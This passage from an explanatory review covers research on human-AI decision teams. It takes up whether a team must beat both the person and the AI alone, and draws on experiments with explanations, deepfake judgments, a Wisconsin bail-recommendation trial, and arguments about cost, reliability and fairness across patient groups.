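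One group of participants saw no explanation of the AI's estimate. A second group saw a standard explanation, called SHAP, which lists how much each fact raised or lowered the estimate. A third group saw the same list with highlights on the facts that gave the AI's estimate information missing from people's own guesses. The researchers determined the highlights from other people's earlier guesses. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's help cut from people's average error.

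| Explanation | AI using all six facts | AI using four facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Standard | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Standard with new highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

With the six-fact model, the new highlights reduced error by about one point more than the standard explanation or no explanation did, and both differences were statistically significant. With the four-fact model, people who saw the highlights improved less than the others. Highlighting seems to help when an AI provides information that is new to people, and may do harm when it provides little.

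The experiment gives less support to the idea that people do better with an AI that has more complementary information. Across all explanations, the difference between the two models was small and not statistically significant, and without explanations people did slightly better with the four-fact model. An existing dataset that the researchers examined does not settle the matter either. It covered four tasks, and the two with the highest complementary information value showed the largest improvements, but of the other two, the one with the higher value showed the smaller improvement.

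All these improvements are over people working alone, so they are evidence of augmentation, not complementary performance. Guo and colleagues also built complementarity into the experiment by hiding the meaning of two facts that one of the models could use. They call the experiment a proof of concept and leave open whether the highlights would help when people and AI systems each have their own information.

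The measure can also show how much people use the advice they receive. In an earlier experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Guo and colleagues compared the information in these decisions with all the available information, including the AI's predictions and features such as a flickering face. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the available information value. People's answers contained about 15 percent before they saw the predictions and only about 30 percent afterward.

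Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on the AI's predictions without processing the information in them. But if people had copied the AI, their answers would have contained about as much information as its predictions, so they must have ignored or diluted much of the advice.

### Turning information into better decisions

An explanation is usually computed from the case and the AI model, so it gives an ideal decision-maker no new information and cannot raise the benchmark. It can only help real people use the information they already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) therefore measures an explanation's value in three ways: the best performance it could allow, how much of that performance people do not already achieve on their own, and how much it changes their decisions. An explanation may do well on the first measure and still fail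 because people already know the information it contains or cannot use it.

A later experiment shows how much potential and actual value can differ. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a text and point out evidence that an existing recommendation had missed. They tested it with 232 people who judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. The recommendation came from one demographic group of human raters rather than from an AI, and the majority verdict of all raters counted as the correct answer.

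Participants were right 49.8 percent of the time with the recommendation alone and 60.9 percent with the language model's list of missed evidence. Others also saw a direct prediction from a model trained for accuracy, which offered the most useful information of any condition, yet they scored only 48.2 percent. The list may have worked better because people could look for the listed evidence in the conversation, whereas a bare prediction gave them no way to check why it differed from the recommendation. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and it doesn't show whether participants with the list beat the prediction model alone.

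### When is a loss a bias?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that most experiments cannot show that a measured loss is due to human bias, because they don't tell participants enough to work out the best decision. Participants need to know their options, the possible outcomes and how the researchers will score their decisions. They also need enough information to work out how likely each outcome is, given what they see.

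Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. The researchers tell participants that an AI predicts delays with 80 percent accuracy, and show them its confidence in each prediction. They don't say how common delays are, or whether the confidence score takes the AI's own prediction into account. Participants who also see explanations accept more wrong predictions, so the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out when to follow the AI without the missing facts. Participants had to guess at them, and the researchers treated different guesses as errors.

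If participants have enough information, researchers can look for the source of a loss. People may start with the wrong idea of how common each outcome is, misread what is on the screen, adjust their beliefs by the wrong amount, or choose badly given what they believe. They may also have misunderstood the task, which is hard to rule out.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer to score against, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged results by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants, so participants may have been pursuing a different goal from the one being measured.

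That last problem also affects studies described above. Bansal's participants earned bonuses for passing certain scores, so someone just below a threshold could have reason to risk an override even if it lowered their expected accuracy. Both the original analysis and the reanalysis counted only correct answers. The house-price experiment from Hullman's own group paid people according to their squared error in dollars, which gives expensive houses more weight, but reported the results as percentage errors.

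If people randomly assigned to see an AI's advice do better than those who don't see it, researchers can still conclude that the advice helped, but not that the unassisted group decided irrationally.

A common objection to this approach is that people don't reason ideally, since they don't update their beliefs by the rules of probability and have limited time and attention. Jessica Hullman, in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, replies that critics confuse a standard with a description. Researchers must define the ideal decision-maker to see where people depart from it. Amin and colleagues use an ideal reasoner in this way to study correlation neglect. Hullman adds that anyone who calls a decision good or bad already assumes a standard, and that it is better to state it. Where people disagree about how to weigh different errors, researchers can repeat the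 analysis with several scoring rules.

This reply justifies using the benchmark to measure performance, but it doesn't show that people could reach it. The ideal decision-maker knows how often the human and the AI are right in every kind of case, which a person might need thousands of examples to learn. Some of what the scale records as discrimination loss may be impossible to remove with any training or explanation.

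## Must a team beat both to be worth using?

The case for requiring complementary performance rests on cost. A team needs both a person and an AI system, so it usually costs more to run than either alone. If one member alone decides at least as well as the team, an organisation can use that member and save the cost of the other. Bansal and colleagues argue from decision theory that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it added utility. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* similarly asks why people should be involved at all if they can do well just by following a more accurate AI.

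The argument works only if law and ethics allow either the human or the AI to act alone, and if the score captures everything that matters about the decision. If both conditions hold, the conclusion follows, and it rules out many human-AI teams. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, the average team performed worse than its better member.

### When a person has to decide

Bansal and colleagues introduce the requirement by recommending teams for decisions where full AI autonomy would be too risky, or where law or ethics forbids it, such as a judge's decision on bail. A court that can't let the AI decide alone must choose between the judge alone and the judge with AI. A team that beats the judge adds utility even if the AI alone would score higher, so augmentation is enough to make the team worth using.

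Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, count an improvement over the unaided human as a success. They study complementary performance, where the team beats both the human and the AI, because it gives the strongest incentive to adopt a team. Campagner and colleagues use the term "AI augmentation" for a team that beats the AI alone, whether or not it beats the human. That is enough for a company whose AI already handles refunds alone and which is thinking of adding a human reviewer. Beating both matters when the human alone, the AI alone and the team are all possible options.

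The AI's accuracy on its own is still useful to know where a rule bars the AI from deciding, because it shows how much the rule lowers or raises accuracy. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, estimated this in a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge either releases the person without a deposit or imposes cash bail. The AI was a simple scoring system, the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, and analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

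The researchers counted a decision as correct if the judge released someone who would not commit a new crime, or imposed bail on someone who would commit one if released. Nobody can observe what a person given bail would have done after release. But because the recommendation was randomly assigned, the share of people who would commit no new crime if released is the same with and without it, apart from chance. Each of these people is either correctly released or given unnecessary bail, so if the recommendation raises correct releases by two percentage points, it must lower unnecessary bail by two points. The researchers could therefore measure the change in errors without knowing the total number of errors in either group.

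Seeing the recommendations made the judge agree with them more often, by about 5.6 percentage points, but did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The AI never decided a case, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds on how its errors would compare with the judge's. The AI alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge, but there was no clear difference in how often the two would release people who went on to commit a crime. Giving the same facts to Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, produced a similar result.

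Whether the judge or the AI does better overall depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted. The judge was clearly better if unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive, and the AI was not shown to be better at any weight the researchers tried. So with equal weights, the trial does not show that the AI alone is less accurate overall, although the paper's abstract describes its performance as worse.

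The judge did no better with the recommendations than without them. The system therefore failed even the weaker test, augmentation, and the court has no reason to use it on accuracy grounds.

### What the score leaves out

The trial's score is also incomplete because it counts bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released, whether or not bail would have prevented it. Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementary performance has this kind of problem in general, and raise four objections to treating it as the gold standard for teams.

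The standard that a team must beat both the human and the AI alone has little theory behind it. Hemmer and colleagues explain why a person and an AI make different errors, but not how the two reconcile their answers. This gap matters for predicting which teams will succeed, but a developer who has already measured the human, the AI and the team can choose among them without knowing why their scores differ.

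Another objection is that researchers can test a team only in hindsight, on cases with known answers. A doctor treating a patient cannot check whether the team beats both its members, and past success may not last if the AI changes, the doctor learns or different patients arrive. The same is true of any accuracy figure, including the AI's own, so this is a reason to repeat the comparison regularly rather than abandon it. This takes more work than an ordinary accuracy check, because someone has to record the person's own answer as well as the AI's and the team's.

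The objection about absolute quality is more serious. Suppose a hospital's AI is right on 90 percent of cases and the team on 89 percent, so the team fails to beat both. The hospital then switches to a weaker AI that is right on 80 percent, the same as its doctors. The new team passes with 84 percent, but patients get worse diagnoses than before. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementary performance compulsory, because organisations would then aim for a relative, pass-or-fail result. They would rather regulators required monitoring, incident reports and new tests after updates.

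Their last objection is that a pass shows neither how large the gain is nor what it cost in time, training and attention.

### A perfect AI

Ferrario and colleagues' clearest counterexample is an AI that never makes a mistake. Its loss is zero, so no team can do better. A person who always follows it will be right every time, yet the team fails the test. An AI that errs once in 1,000 cases raises almost the same problem, since a team could correct at most one error per 1,000 cases and only a very large trial could detect that improvement.

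A defender of the requirement could count ties as passes, as Ferrario and colleagues mention in a footnote. The footnote also suggests requiring a minimum improvement, but no team can improve on a perfect AI. Counting ties weakens the original argument, though, because a rational developer would not pay for a person who only ever agrees with the AI. A patient deciding whether to believe the diagnosis should still believe it, even though the developer has no reason to add the second member.

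Ferrario and colleagues ask when a patient is justified in accepting a team's diagnosis. Their answer draws on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. The patient is justified if the person, the AI and the procedure they follow form a reliable process. A history of beating both members is evidence of this, because it suggests that either member alone would have been less reliable. But such a history isn't necessary for reliability, since no team can beat a perfect AI, or sufficient, since two poor members can improve on their own scores and still be unreliable. Other evidence of reliability includes tests under realistic conditions, staff training and monitoring for errors.

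They imagine a mathematics student, Jack, who uses a chatbot that often makes mistakes. Jack checks its steps against his textbooks and catches many of its errors. The chatbot sometimes helps him find his own errors too. A classmate who wants to copy Jack's homework has some reason to trust the answers, but would have more reason if anyone had tested the chatbot properly on mathematics.

This is a sensible account of what a good record is evidence for. But it has no rule for combining the different kinds of evidence, so it lists what a developer could check when choosing between an AI and a team without settling the choice. The scores of the human, the AI and the team are still the most direct evidence for that choice.

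### Putting a price on the gain

To take account of size and cost, Ferrario and colleagues propose a measure they call efficient complementarity. For a team that beats both members, they calculate

net gain = (L_better − L_team) − λc

L_better is the loss of whichever member does better alone, and c is the time (in minutes) or money that working as a team takes. The conversion rate λ is the smallest reduction in loss an institution will accept for each unit of c. The team's net gain is the amount by which its loss falls below L_better, minus λc. The team is efficient if this net gain is positive.

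Suppose the team in the 100-question example scores 88, four more than the AI alone, and the human's work takes 200 minutes. The team then avoids one error for every 50 minutes of human work. An institution would use the team if it were willing to spend that much time to avoid an error, and would otherwise use the AI alone.

Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory where a human-AI team may not be worth the extra work and delay. An examiner and a voice-recognition tool compare robbery calls with interviews of suspects. Both are highly accurate and they usually agree, so working together improves the results only slightly. But the examiner must document every extra step well enough to defend it in court, and other cases have to wait.

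The verdict depends heavily on λ. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that hospitals would set it high because they treat interaction as burdensome. But mistakes in hospitals do serious harm, which is a reason to set it low and accept more interaction to avoid each one. Ferrario and colleagues are right to insist that institutions report and justify their choice of λ.

The formula also applies only to teams that beat both members. A team that only matches the better member's accuracy gets no credit, even if the AI halves the time the person needs.

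A defender of the standard can answer this by including time and cost in the score. Bansal and colleagues encourage researchers to extend the standard beyond accuracy in this way, but point out that the aims can conflict. For example, people who must answer before they see the AI's advice may think more independently, but they lose the chance to work faster.

If the score included every benefit and drawback, requiring a team to beat both the human and the AI alone would amount to little more than "choose the best option". A developer should obviously do that, but experiments that report only accuracy could not show whether a team meets the requirement.

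### Who gains and who loses

A lower average error can leave some people worse off. Donahue and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which doctors rate the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and patients fall into two groups of equal size. The table shows the average error in points.

| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Second group | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
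| All patients | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team beats both the doctor and the AI on average, but patients in the second group are better off with the doctor alone. The gap between the groups almost disappears, partly because the second group's error rises. In another of Donahue and colleagues' examples, the team beats both members, but the gap is slightly wider than with either alone.

They also prove that a team cannot beat both members if it has lower error than the human alone in every group. The proof assumes that the team's error in each group lies between the human's and the AI's. If the team does better than the human in every group, the AI must also do better than the human in every group. Always following the AI would then give every group the lowest error, so the team cannot beat the AI.

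Donahue and colleagues conclude that at least one group must do worse, but their proof shows only that at least one group fails to gain. If the doctors in the example had ignored the AI for the second group, that group's error would have stayed at 0.35 and the overall average error would have fallen to 0.39. The assumption may also fail for groups such as women or older patients, which contain many kinds of case. A team that follows the AI on some of those cases and the doctor on others could beat both within each group. A team can therefore achieve complementary performance without harming any group, but harm to one group is still a risk to check for.

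Their result also counts against requiring a team to beat both when a doctor has to make the decision anyway. An AI that is more accurate than the doctors for every group could help them with all of their patients, but in this model the team could never beat the AI alone. A hospital that insisted on complementary performance would have to reject that AI.

Results by group can reveal differences that don't show up in the average. In the Wisconsin trial, the overall comparison between the judge and the AI alone was inconclusive when both types of error counted equally. But for non-white arrestees, the AI alone had a significantly higher error rate than the judge.

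### A standard to design for

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, that researchers should do more to test how well people and AI perform together. The usual tests focus on whether an AI can outperform people by itself, which they think steers developers towards replacing people. They want team tests to lead developers to build systems that complement human abilities. They would keep solo tests for basic screening, and their proposed first benchmark, on software problems, would measure people alone and AI alone as well as teams.

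The rational-developer argument takes the human and the AI as given, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with which AI systems developers build. A team may do worse than its AI alone today because nobody designed the AI to work with people. Hemmer and colleagues' image experiment gives this some support, since the model they trained to complement people was the better partner. But Kulveit and colleagues do not show that different tests would lead to different products. Their argument is a good reason to measure team performance but a weak reason to use a team that does worse than its AI, because better incentives for developers don't help a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis today.

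Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that complementary performance should remain the goal of team design, since otherwise one could rely on humans or AI alone. They also hold that people must keep authority over consequential decisions, because an AI cannot bear responsibility for harm. On their view, those decisions cannot be left to the AI alone, so performing worse than the AI alone is not enough reason to abandon the team.

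If a person who must make the final decision does worse with the AI's help than the AI does alone, that may be a reason to redesign the team. The person may be overruling good advice, and designers can look for a better division of work. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that in lending, for example, an AI could score applications while loan officers decide borderline cases and explain decisions to applicants. The researchers would judge such a team on its workload and recovery from errors as well as its accuracy. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for complementary performance comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes, so it is uncertain how well these designs would work over years of use in a bank or hospital.
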